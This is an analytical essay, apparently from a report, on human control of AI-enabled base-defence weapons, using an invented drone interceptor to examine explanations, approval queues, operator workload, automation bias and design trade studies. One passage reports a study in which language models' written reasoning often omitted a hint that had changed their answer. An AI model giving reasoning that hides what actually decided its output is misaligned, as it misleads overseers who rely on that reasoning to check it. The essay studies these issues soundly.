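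A study excerpted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) found that trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions and the stakes they perceived, as well as with the information in the interface. The Australian Army Research Centre put people through realistic simulations of decisions on lethal force and found that they may not take an AI aid's data into account at all. Before comparing explanations, the invented programme should therefore check that its operators look at them.

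### Plausible but false explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. Marijan's warning about simpler models applies more widely, because a network may combine millions of numbers to reach a label, and any sentence short enough for an operator to use leaves out nearly all of them.

Suppose a supplier trains a recogniser on photographs that show drones mostly against clear sky and birds mostly against trees. The recogniser learns to treat a plain background as a sign of a drone. To explain the recogniser's labels, the supplier fits a simple second model that uses only size, speed and rotor sound. Drones in the supplier's data are also small, steady and noisy, so the second model reproduces 95 per cent of the labels and gives "rotor sound" as the reason. The operator finds this reasonable. Later, a silent glider flies past against a clear sky, and the recogniser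 labels it a drone because of the plain background. The earlier explanations gave the operator no reason to expect this error, because they left out the background.

Language models make the problem worse, because they can write a fluent reason for almost anything. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and need not match the computation that produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic put hints to the answers into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such hints more often. But the experiment shows that step-by-step reasoning can omit the factor that decided the answer.

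People are not good at spotting faulty explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which users believed long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their accuracy did not improve. Much of the increase in reliance came in cases where the prediction was wrong. A console that explained each classification in confident prose could therefore leave operators worse off than one that showed only the label.

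*Adjust for Trust* proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to reduce unjustified doubt without encouraging unjustified trust. This is reasonable, but the system would have to estimate the operator's trust correctly during an attack.

Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by altering the input it is based on. If the console lists rotor sound as a reason, they mute the sound and run the recogniser again. If the explanation is faithful, the recogniser's confidence should fall further than when they alter something not in the explanation, such as the sky. This test would expose the invented supplier's false reason in minutes. However, a picture with a patch blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the recogniser may change its label for that reason alone. The buyer should therefore ask for several kinds of alteration, including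 natural ones such as the same drone filmed against trees.

### Whether the operator needs the system's reasons

If explanations may be false and often fail to help, Wood's view that soldiers can do without them becomes more attractive. Wood's later paper, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, extends this view by proposing that people be treated as "handlers" of opaque systems. A military dog's handler cannot explain how the dog makes decisions, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave and is responsible for letting it off the leash. Wood argues that people's trust in animals and machines comes more from familiarity than from technical knowledge. A pilot, for example, may sense that something is wrong with an aircraft before any instrument shows it.

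Under Wood's proposal, handlers would take part in the system's training, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. After a mission they would help the technicians find faults, and they would have a say in retraining. Wood also says that a weapon must be reliable and predictable enough for its users to control its effects, and that an egregiously unpredictable one is unlawful however well its handler knows it. Explanations could help a handler who knows the system well or create a false sense of security, and Wood leaves that question to experiments.

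The analogy is weakest where it matters most to a buyer, because a dog changes slowly but an update can change a recogniser overnight without changing how the console looks. The operator's feel for the old version may then be misleading. Wood acknowledges that networked machines, unlike dogs, can spread a single failure across many platforms. Operators may also get too little feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition can be trusted only where the environment is regular and people have had enough chance to learn from the results. A dog handler gets that practice every day, but the operator of the invented system may see a real attack twice a year. The programme would therefore have to supply the experience through simulated raids and repeat them after each update.

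Lawyers also object that if an attack is based only on an unexplained label, it is hard to say what grounds the attacker has for believing the target is lawful. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. In its Galić judgment of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably believe, on the information available, that the target was lawful. Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers argued in 2021 that the law of armed conflict does not prohibit opaque AI as such, but that using a fully opaque system could violate it, because nobody could adequately foresee or explain the system's behaviour.

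Wood could fairly reply that a good test record is itself a reason for belief. Soldiers rely on radar without understanding it, and no court expects them to describe its circuits, because the legal question is what grounds the attacker had, not how the machine works. But a test record describes the recogniser's performance in general. As the earlier calculation showed, the labels may be right far less often at a real base, so an attacker who knows only the trial figure has much weaker grounds than it suggests.

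The operator can have grounds for a launch that are independent of the recogniser. When a single intruder approaches the invented base, the operator can see four rotors and no cockpit on the camera, and can check that the object sends no friendly signal and is not on the flight schedule. Those grounds are intelligible even if the network's label depended on the sky. In a massed attack, the grounds have to come from the commander's earlier decision to close the zone and from evidence that friendly aircraft have stayed out. A buyer can make sure the operator has grounds in both cases without solving the problem of explaining a neural network.

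That solution would not work if the supplier offered an upgrade that used the same kind of recogniser to pick out the people who launched the drones, from the way they move in video taken at a distance. A farmer and a drone pilot may look alike on the screen, and a commander cannot close the countryside to civilians. The operator would then have to decide using only the label and whatever reason the software gave for it. Familiarity with the system would not supply the missing evidence, and a more fluent explanation would only make its absence harder to notice. The buyer should refuse that use unless some other source can identify the people.

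## Giving the operator authority that works in practice

An operator may have good reason to refuse a launch and still be unable to prevent it. A buyer can require a refuse button in the contract, but the operator may not have time to use it if too many alerts arrive or each one takes too long to check. The operator may also have stopped checking them.

### Six forms of authority

Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes three kinds of control that diplomats and researchers now widely accept: limits on the weapon itself (such as which targets it may attack), limits on where it is used, and human interaction with it during use. People set the first two before an engagement. Interaction covers several powers, which need different equipment. In the invented base-defence system, these powers might look like this.

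| Form | Time | Information | Skill | Radio link | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits beforehand | Hours, before any attack | Map, flight schedule, the recogniser's known errors | Planning | None once the limits are loaded | The interceptor keeps to the limits |
| Approve each launch | About 12 seconds per alert | Evidence of what the object is | Recognising aircraft | Console to launch box | No launch |
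| Refuse within a time window | The same, before the window closes | The same, and a countdown | The same, and constant attention | Console to launch box | No launch |
| Redirect | Several seconds | Positions of interceptors and aircraft | Setting priorities | Two-way, in flight | Treat as a lost power to stop |
| Stop | About five seconds, and braking time | A sign that something is wrong | Little, with practice | One short message, in flight | Turn back, or finish if the zone is closed |
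| Take manual control | Several seconds, then all of the operator's attention | Live video, speed and height | Piloting | Continuous video with little delay | Automatic control resumes and brings it home |

Requiring an operator to approve launches differs from letting the operator refuse them in what happens when the operator does nothing, although the two look alike on a console and are neighbouring levels on most scales of automation. Suppose five drone alerts arrive together, each with a 30-second limit. At 12 seconds per review, the operator finishes two. If launches need approval, the other three drones go unopposed. If the operator can only refuse launches, as with the Patriot air-defence missile in its automatic mode, three interceptors launch at objects that nobody has examined.

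A refusal window also lets a launch go ahead when the operator can't refuse because the console has crashed. The launch box in the invented example should therefore start the countdown only while it receives a signal that the console is working, and the console should send that signal only if the operator has touched a control recently. A buried cable between the console and the launch boxes would protect approval and refusal from jamming, but redirecting, stopping or steering an interceptor in flight would still depend on radio.

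An operator can't stop an interceptor in the last few seconds before impact. At 20 metres a second, the interceptor needs 40 metres to brake, so it must start braking at least two seconds before it would hit a hovering object. If the radio takes half a second and the operator needs five seconds to notice a problem and press the button, the problem must appear at least 7.5 seconds before impact for the operator to stop the interceptor in time. On a 40-second flight, that means the operator can act in time only on problems that appear in the first 32.5 seconds. A console that still shows a bright recall button after that point is misleading.

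A machine's response to losing its link should depend on what the link was protecting. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone that lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses contact with its operators. Landing is a good default for an aircraft that carries only cameras. For the invented interceptor, the right default depends on who else is flying. When helicopters are visiting, the operator's ability to recall the interceptor is the last protection for their crews, so it should turn back if it loses its link, even though an attacker could then defeat it by jamming. When the commander has closed the zone to friendly aircraft, it can finish the attack.

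Manual control is often the least useful form of authority, even though it sounds like the fullest. It takes all of the operator's attention for one vehicle, and operators who rarely fly lose the skill. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared where the lens pointed and were glad to leave roll and pitch to software. The operator in the invented example would likewise gain more from aiming a ground camera at a doubtful object than from steering the interceptor with a joystick.

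### How short a decision can be

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a minimum decision window of five seconds for AI-enabled weapons, with an exception for time-critical defensive systems. ARI bases the figure mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car, which it summarises in *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less.

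These studies apply most directly to taking manual control. A driver who looks up already understands roads and the car's purpose, but an operator approving a launch has to work out what an unfamiliar object is. Five seconds may therefore be too short for approval. The argument for an upper limit is weaker still. ARI cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder for soldiers to identify friend and foe. Those delays left soldiers with old data, which doesn't happen when an operator spends ten seconds examining a live picture.

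A minimum window also applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't guarantee enough time when alerts overlap. If the five alerts each stay open for at least five seconds but all open at once, the operator may have as little as one second for each. A requirement should specify how much attention the operator can give each decision at a stated rate of alerts. The exception for defensive systems would probably exempt the invented system from the rule, so its buyer would have to choose its own figure.

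### How many machines one person can direct

Researchers call the number of vehicles that one operator can handle "fan-out". A simple formula for it came out of work by Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

One operator can handle NT / IT + 1 vehicles. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore it. After attending to one vehicle (the "+ 1"), the operator has time to attend to NT / IT others before the first needs attention again. If a hypothetical interceptor can fly for 40 seconds between interactions of 10 seconds each, one operator can handle 40 / 10 + 1 = 5 interceptors.

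The formula assumes that the vehicles are identical, that times are constant, that the vehicles need attention one after another, and that the operator switches between them instantly. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting time, because vehicles queue for attention and operators need a moment to work out again what each one is doing. If this adds six seconds to each interaction, the fan-out in the example falls to 40 / 16 + 1 = 3.5, or three whole interceptors. A buyer should treat a supplier's fan-out figure as an upper limit.

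The choice of an "acceptable level" can change the calculated fan-out more than any of these corrections. An interceptor may chase its target well for 40 seconds without help, so a supplier who measures only the pursuit gets a neglect time of 40 seconds. If the operator must also check every ten seconds for a helicopter entering the area, the neglect time falls to ten seconds and the fan-out is two.

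### The DARPA swarm trials

One person can direct far more than five robots by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the last field exercise of a DARPA swarm programme, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that a single human can. On the main days of data collection, one commander at a time directed 81 to 93 real ground and air robots in a mock town, together with 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a room with no view of the robots.

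Commanders loaded a mission plan made in advance and started each phase when they judged the conditions right. They could add orders, such as to watch a particular building, and the software picked suitable robots nearby. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds*, Adams compares this with a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. In terms of fan-out, a commander who handles a hundred robots as five groups of 20 has only five things to attend to.

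The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every few seconds from their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice and from the noise in the room. The estimates crossed the threshold for overload in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 cases. If each case covers five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Overload could matter far more during an attack than while robots are searching empty buildings.

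The commanders' own accounts are more useful to a buyer than the average. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the automatic allocation of robots and had to choose each robot by hand. On one shift the software had been mixing real and simulated aircraft, and the commander had to launch only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew outside. On another occasion the position data fell at least half a minute behind, and the commander went on giving orders while "flying blind". Both commanders still had every control they were supposed to have, but bad allocation and old data had made those controls much harder to use well.

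The trials leave several gaps for weapons buyers. The only two commanders had both spent four years developing the system. Other people changed batteries, kept the launch area safe and relayed messages. Printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians, so nobody had to work out what an object was, which is the hardest part of the invented operator's job. The headset ruled out eye tracking, so the visual part of the workload estimate came from a model of someone supervising a single drone. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same programme, which set out to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles. The two teams' work is good evidence that one person can manoeuvre a large swarm, but it offers little evidence that one person can judge a hundred possible targets.

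Adding a second person also creates work. When the two commanders shared a swarm on the final day, they divided their team's part of the town between them. One reported a lower workload, but the other reported a higher one because of the talking in the room and the need to work out whose orders had caused events near the boundary.

### The approval queue

Groups do not help with approvals if each launch needs its own decision. Suppose that the invented operator must finish reviewing an alert within 30 seconds of its arrival, which keeps 20 of the 50 available seconds in reserve for faster intruders. Reviews average 12 seconds, so the operator can complete five a minute. Alerts arrive at random, review times vary at random (with an exponential distribution), and the operator takes alerts in order and finishes even the late ones. Over a long period, the share that miss the deadline is

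share late = exp(−(μ − λ) × T)

where μ is the number of reviews the operator can complete per minute, λ the number of alerts per minute and T the deadline in minutes. At two alerts a minute the share is exp(−(5 − 2) × 0.5) = exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent. At four a minute it is exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent. At five or more, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts.

The operator is busy 40 per cent of the time at two alerts a minute and 80 per cent at four. Planners who looked only at busy time might therefore accept both rates, although more than half of the decisions come too late at four alerts a minute. The same method gives the effect of some possible changes.

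| Arrangement | Late at two alerts a minute | Late at four alerts a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, reviews averaging 12 seconds | 22% | 61% |
| One operator, every review exactly 12 seconds | 5% | 46% |
| One operator, reviews averaging 8 seconds | 6% | 17% |
| Two operators sharing one queue, reviews averaging 12 seconds | 9% | 12% |

A standard routine that removes the very long reviews nearly solves the problem on a quiet day but does little on a busy one. A second operator helps more if both draw from the same queue. If each took half of the four alerts in a separate queue, 22 per cent would be late, because one operator could be idle while the other had alerts waiting. These figures leave out the burden of coordination that the swarm commanders noticed.

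Having the operator review alerts faster adds no cost, but it reduces accuracy. Suppose that of every 40 alerts, 36 are drones and four are friendly aircraft. The operator refuses 95 per cent of the alerts for friendly aircraft when reviews average 12 seconds, but only 80 per cent when they average eight, and never refuses an alert for a real drone. At four alerts a minute, the results depend on what the system does when a decision is late.

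| Rule and pace | Drones with no launch in time | Launches at friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed, 12 seconds | 22 | 0.1 |
| Approval needed, 8 seconds | 6 | 0.7 |
| Launch unless refused, 12 seconds | 0 | 2.5 |
| Launch unless refused, 8 seconds | 0 | 1.4 |

When launches need approval, operators who hurry stop 16 more drones but launch at friendly aircraft more often. With a refusal window, hurrying makes launches at friendly aircraft less common, because a quick look is better than none. Training operators to take their time would therefore suit only the console that requires approval.

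The accuracy figures are invented, so a programme would have to measure the accuracy of its own operators. The assumed arrival pattern is also optimistic, because attackers send drones in bunches. Sorting alerts by time remaining and dropping alerts for drones that can no longer be stopped would help, but the console should show the operator how many alerts it has dropped.

### Whether operators still check

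Even an operator with enough time may simply agree with the machine. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and how the adviser was described also affected how often they changed their minds. This suggests that a one-day introduction to AI could take an operator from distrusting it to relying on it too much, but the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it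 does not show what a course would do. Its participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with nothing at stake.

In another 2024 experiment, Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated higher-stakes decisions. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory what one of them had shown and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot or an on-screen AI then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answers. When it disagreed with them, most did, although its advice was random. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to 50 per cent. Deferring makes sense when memory is poor and the adviser is usually right, but these participants had no evidence that it was. A tired operator at the end of a night shift could be in a similar position after a system update, when past performance may no longer show whether the system is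 reliable.

Puscas adds that people who only supervise cannot stay attentive for long, however good the interface is. Small prompts to check the system's status may help. Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness underlies many military displays, told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks. For the invented operator, one such task might be classifying a few objects each hour before the console shows the recogniser's label. This would also give the programme a record of how well the operator judges without help.

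Another method comes from airport security, where scanners sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into a real bag's scan to test whether the screener notices. The hypothetical console could show two false drone labels a day, so that an operator who would otherwise see a real error once in 200 days regularly has errors to correct. The engineers would have to ensure that no test alert could launch an interceptor, and the console would have to suspend the tests once an attack began.

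### The Canadian authority pathway

A buyer can also require a console that guides the operator through the decision. Ming Hou and colleagues at Defence Research and Development Canada, the Canadian defence ministry's science agency, developed a decision aid called the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. It sets out the steps that operators of an uncrewed aircraft must complete before releasing a weapon, such as identifying the target, checking the rules of engagement and getting permission from the right commander. The display shows which steps are complete, so operators under pressure can see which remain.

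In 2018 the aid was taken to Autonomous Warrior, a multinational exercise at Jervis Bay in Australia. It was part of Allied IMPACT, a control station that several allied countries built jointly so that a small crew could direct many uncrewed vehicles. Such an exercise is a good test of whether crews can use the aid alongside their other work, but measuring how many wrongful engagements it prevents would require repeated scenarios in which one step ought to fail, and a second group of crews working without the aid.

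The pathway's main advantage is that it records what the operator had confirmed before approving, whereas a single "approve" button records only that somebody pressed it. For the single intruder, the operator of the invented console might have to check the camera picture, the friendly signal, the flight schedule and the interceptor's path in turn. At three seconds each, the four checks would take the full 12 seconds.

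Software could fill in the schedule and friendly-signal steps automatically, saving about half of that time. But if it also filled in the camera step from the recogniser's output, the operator would only be checking that output against itself. The buyer should specify which steps the operator must complete from the raw picture.

### Whether a human check is enough

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), held in Washington on 16 September 2026, examined the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot itself pass legislation. Witnesses told it that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.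 Human Rights Watch, which testified, had briefed United Nations diplomats in June. Its briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warned that speed can defeat the precautions meant to protect civilians and that people tend to defer to machines. The five listed witnesses came from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university, and none represented the armed forces or a supplier.

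Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said that AI can do in seconds work that once took hours or days. Cooper and the witnesses could both be right. If software produces targets 20 times faster and the number of reviewers stays the same, a person can still make every final decision, but with a twentieth of the time for each.

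H.R. 9729, a bill introduced in July, would write human responsibility into law. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) says the bill addresses the right question, but argues that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". The bill would require the Pentagon to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates each use of force. For intentionally lethal uses, it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means that oversight alone would be enough, and oversight could mean a refusal window. In the queue example, that window let 2.5 of every four friendly aircraft be attacked. A more useful provision, reported in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would require AI-generated targets to be verified by a source that does not use AI.

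The case for human judgment comes partly from experience of combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The fire hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos accepts that AI might have flagged a contradiction in the reports, but thinks machines should inform such decisions and never make them. Soldiers in close combat have to infer from context whether, for example, a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. A person can also take responsibility, as Ramos immediately did over the radio.

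The story supports the argument from responsibility better than the argument from accuracy, since an experienced leader with good information still made the wrong decision. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude or the open ocean. The sky over the invented base is more cluttered than those places but less cluttered than a street, and some of the objects in it are helicopters with people on board.

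*Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), makes the opposing argument that a human check, though necessary for accountability, cannot secure a system by itself. An operator cannot catch manipulation that the display does not reveal. If an enemy feeds false positions to the invented radar, for example, even a careful operator will approve launches at targets that are not there. The operator also may not keep up with fast systems. LASR therefore wants the check to be part of a wider approach that includes stress testing and systems able to recover from an attack.

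CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, recommends that the United Nations talks concentrate on preventing mistaken engagements instead of on human control as a process. One advantage is that a buyer can count mistaken engagements. But a rule based only on outcomes would be hard to apply before the first accident, because serious mistakes are rare and may not occur in trials. Such a rule also does not settle who is responsible for a mistake when nobody made the decision.

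LASR's argument is stronger on preventing errors, and it does not conflict with Ramos's point about responsibility. A programme can require a person to answer for every launch without assuming that this person will catch every error. In the queue example with a refusal window, the operator reviews only 39 per cent of the friendly aircraft in time and catches 95 per cent of those. The operator therefore protects about 37 per cent of friendly aircraft, and the invented programme should enter that figure in its risk assessment. To protect the rest, it needs measures that work without the operator's attention, such as closing the zone or blocking launches at anything that sends a friendly signal.

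## Trading the three requirements against performance

When the operator of the hypothetical base-defence system is busy, every way of protecting friendly aircraft has a drawback. Closing the zone, for example, keeps the base's own helicopters on the ground. A programme can weigh these drawbacks in a trade study, a recorded comparison of candidate designs against conflicting requirements.

### The trade study

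For an autonomous system, the study has seven steps:

1. Fix what no design may give up: compliance with the law, a stated level of safety and a stop function that works.
2. Choose measures for everything else, with a minimum where one is needed.
3. Remove designs that miss a fixed requirement or a minimum.
4. Remove designs that another design beats on every measure.
5. Compare the designs that remain.
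6. Vary the assumptions and see whether the choice changes.
7. Record the choice, the reasons for it and who accepted the remaining risk.

*The Trade Study Process* (Sabetto and Gately, 2021) distinguishes requirements, which every option must meet, from criteria, which the team uses to compare options. A threshold requirement is a minimum that a design must meet whatever its other merits. No system that launches interceptors is perfectly safe, so the safety threshold needs a figure. The invented programme might accept at most three launches at friendly aircraft per 10,000 friendly flights. It should set the figure before bids arrive, since a team with a favourite could otherwise choose a threshold that its favourite passes.

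The measures should cover the people and the machine together. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. A buyer who compares recognisers only on accuracy could likewise choose one that is unusable in the field.

Suppose the programme receives five designs. Design E's interceptors ignore the stop command once they have locked on to a target.

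| Design | Intruders stopped | Launches at friendly aircraft per 10,000 friendly flights | Launches that operators foresee | Working stop function | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 6 | 75% | Yes | 64 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 85% | Yes | 61 |
| C | 86% | 1 | 92% | Yes | 58 |
| D | 84% | 3 | 80% | Yes | 40 |
| E | 97% | 2 | 88% | No | 80 |

E fails on the stop function and A on safety. B beats D on all three measures, so only B and C remain.

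### What a single score hides

The last column shows the weighted total each design would get if the team skipped these steps. It converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, then gives half the weight to intruders stopped and a quarter to each of the other two. The two highest-scoring designs are the two that the programme must not buy. Adding the stop function to the score doesn't solve the problem. If it carried a tenth of the weight and E scored zero on it, E would still lead A by 72 to 68.

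The total hides the failure because good results on one measure offset bad results on another. In Sabetto and Gately's worked example, a fictional agency with few engineers compares four data processors. Product A scores zero for integration work because it would take 550 hours to install, but it still comes second overall. If the winner were withdrawn, an agency going by the total would choose the product its engineers were least able to take on.

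*Decision Management*, by Chilli, Roedler and colleagues, uses the term "walk-away point" for a result so poor that the decision maker rejects the design whatever its other merits. It gives that result a value of zero. The zero lowers the design's total score but doesn't rule the design out, so the team still has to remove it.

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, warns against weighting a criterion by how important it sounds. Safety, for example, may get a very high weight even if the best and worst options hardly differ on it. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much the step from the worst result to the best is worth on each criterion.

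The guide also advises analysts to notice when someone cannot state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. Adding scores is valid only if the value of one measure does not depend on the level of another. Explainability often fails this condition. An explanation that takes five seconds to read is valuable to an operator with 50 seconds and nearly worthless to one with six, so no fixed weight for explainability suits both.

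With only B and C left, the team can compare them without a score. Suppose the base expects 50 intruders and 2,000 friendly flights a year. C would let two more intruders through each year than B, while B would launch at one more friendly aircraft every five years than C. Many commanders would choose C. In a war with 1,000 intruders and 200 friendly flights a year, C would let 40 more intruders through each year and B would launch at one more friendly aircraft every 50 years, so B looks better. If both designs use the same hardware, the buyer could ask for both settings and specify who may change them.

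For public spending, Britain's Government Analysis Function allows weighted scoring only to reduce a long list of options to a shortlist. Officials then have to compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

The final record should name a person with the authority to accept the risk and include the figures that person saw. It should also list the changes that would end the acceptance, such as a retrained recogniser or a move to another base. Chilli and colleagues recommend a review by people who do not answer to the programme manager, and a "premortem", in which trusted experts argue against a decision before anyone makes it. For the invented system, those experts might ask how the programme would explain a downed helicopter.

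### Choosing the recogniser

Accuracy alone can mislead a buyer choosing between an opaque recogniser and a readable one. Suppose the opaque recogniser labels 96 per cent of objects correctly, but operators catch only 20 per cent of its errors because they cannot see what it relied on. The readable one labels 93 per cent correctly, and operators catch 60 per cent of its errors. Uncaught errors then affect 3.2 per cent of objects with the opaque recogniser and 2.8 per cent with the readable one.

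| Per 1,000 objects | Opaque | Readable |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the recogniser | 40 | 70 |
| Errors the operator catches | 8 | 42 |
| Errors left | 32 (3.2%) | 28 (2.8%) |

The less accurate recogniser gives the better result. But its advantage disappears if operators catch fewer than about 54 per cent of its errors, because 7 per cent × (1 − 0.54) is about 3.2 per cent.

The evidence gives little reason to expect a catch rate that high. In the transparency experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the fullest display raised the rejection rate for wrong advice by 26 percentage points. A similar gain here would raise the catch rate from 20 to 46 per cent. A readable model may help more than a better display, but the supplier should have to demonstrate that with trained operators.

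Operators also overrule some correct labels. If a is the recogniser's accuracy, c the share of its errors that operators catch and w the share of its correct labels that they wrongly overrule, then

final error rate = (1 − a) × (1 − c) + a × w

The formula assumes that an operator who overrules a wrong label always chooses the right one. Readable reasons may lead operators to intervene more often, sometimes wrongly. If operators overrule 0.5 per cent of the opaque recogniser's correct labels and 1 per cent of the readable one's, the final error rate is 3.68 per cent for the opaque recogniser and 3.73 per cent for the readable one, which no longer has the lower rate.

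Lack of time has a larger effect, because operators can catch errors only in the labels they review. If they review a share s of the objects and overrule no correct labels, the opaque recogniser leaves 40 − 8s errors per 1,000 objects and the readable one leaves 70 − 42s. The readable recogniser therefore leaves fewer errors only when operators review more than about 88 per cent of the objects. In the approval queue with two alerts a minute, operators finished 78 per cent of reviews in time, which would leave about 34 errors with the opaque recogniser and 37 with the readable one. In a massed attack with automatic launching and no review, the opaque recogniser would leave 40 errors and the readable one 70.

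The type of error matters too. Suppose the opaque recogniser labels a friendly aircraft as a drone in two of its 32 remaining errors, and the readable one does so in six of its 28. The readable recogniser makes fewer errors but endangers three times as many aircrews. The programme should therefore set a separate threshold for this type of error before it compares totals.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) also describes hybrids, in which a readable model decides the simple cases and passes the complicated ones to a black box. Passing on more cases makes the hybrid more accurate but less readable. For the invented system, a hybrid could give the operator clear reasons for ordinary quadcopters and birds, but it would give none for the odd-looking objects, which are the ones most worth checking.

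### Explaining an action or doing what the operator expects

Predictability and explainability can partly replace each other. Operators need little explanation when a machine does what they expect, but they need a justification when it takes an unexpected but better route. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) presents a way for a robot's planning software to calculate this trade-off.

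The robot and the person each have a model of the task, including what the robot can do and what its surroundings are like. An explanation is a list of corrections to the person's model. The software looks for a plan and an explanation that minimise

|E| + α × (C − C*)

where |E| is the number of corrections, C is what the plan costs the robot, C* is the cost of the robot's cheapest plan, and α sets how much the extra cost matters. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must look like the best one to a person who has received the explanation. If α is zero, the software chooses the plan that needs the least explaining. If α is high, it chooses the robot's cheapest plan and explains as much as necessary.

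In an invented example, workers at the base have taken down a water tower, moved a fuel store and raised a height limit since the operator's last briefing. An interceptor's shortest route depends on all three changes. Another route depends only on the tower's removal, and the familiar route depends on none of the changes. The table gives the value to be minimised, with each route's length measured in seconds of flight.

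| Route | Flight time | Corrections | α = 1 | α = 1/3 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 40 s | 3 | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| Past the missing tower | 44 s | 1 | 5 | **2.3** | 1.4 |
| Familiar | 50 s | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | **1** |

A buyer can derive α from reading time. If the interceptor waits while the operator reads and each correction takes three seconds, α should be 1/3. The total delays are then 9, 7 and 10 seconds, so the middle route is best. Telling the operator about all three changes at the morning briefing would be better, because the interceptor could then take the shortest route without having to explain it. The ban on crossing the village should be a hard constraint on the interceptor, because no time saving should outweigh it.

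Chakraborti and colleagues tested the idea with 27 people who judged a search robot's routes on a map. The robot's most efficient plans scored 5.5 on average, where lower is better, and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans scored 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that matched people's expectations scored 16 and needed none. People asked for explanations about as often with the compromise plans as with the most efficient ones, because neither matched their map. Even with the expected plans, which were the least efficient, they asked about a third of the time.

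The method assumes that the software knows what the person believes, which is doubtful after a change of shift. It also leaves out the mental effort of following an explanation. And it was slow, taking about 93 minutes on one test problem with ten differences between the two models. For now, it is more useful for planning standard routes in advance than for choosing one during an attack.

### Whether accuracy and readability conflict

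The recogniser calculation assumed that the readable model was less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When data is organised into meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past offences, Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. Three short rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product used in American courts that uses more than 130 factors.

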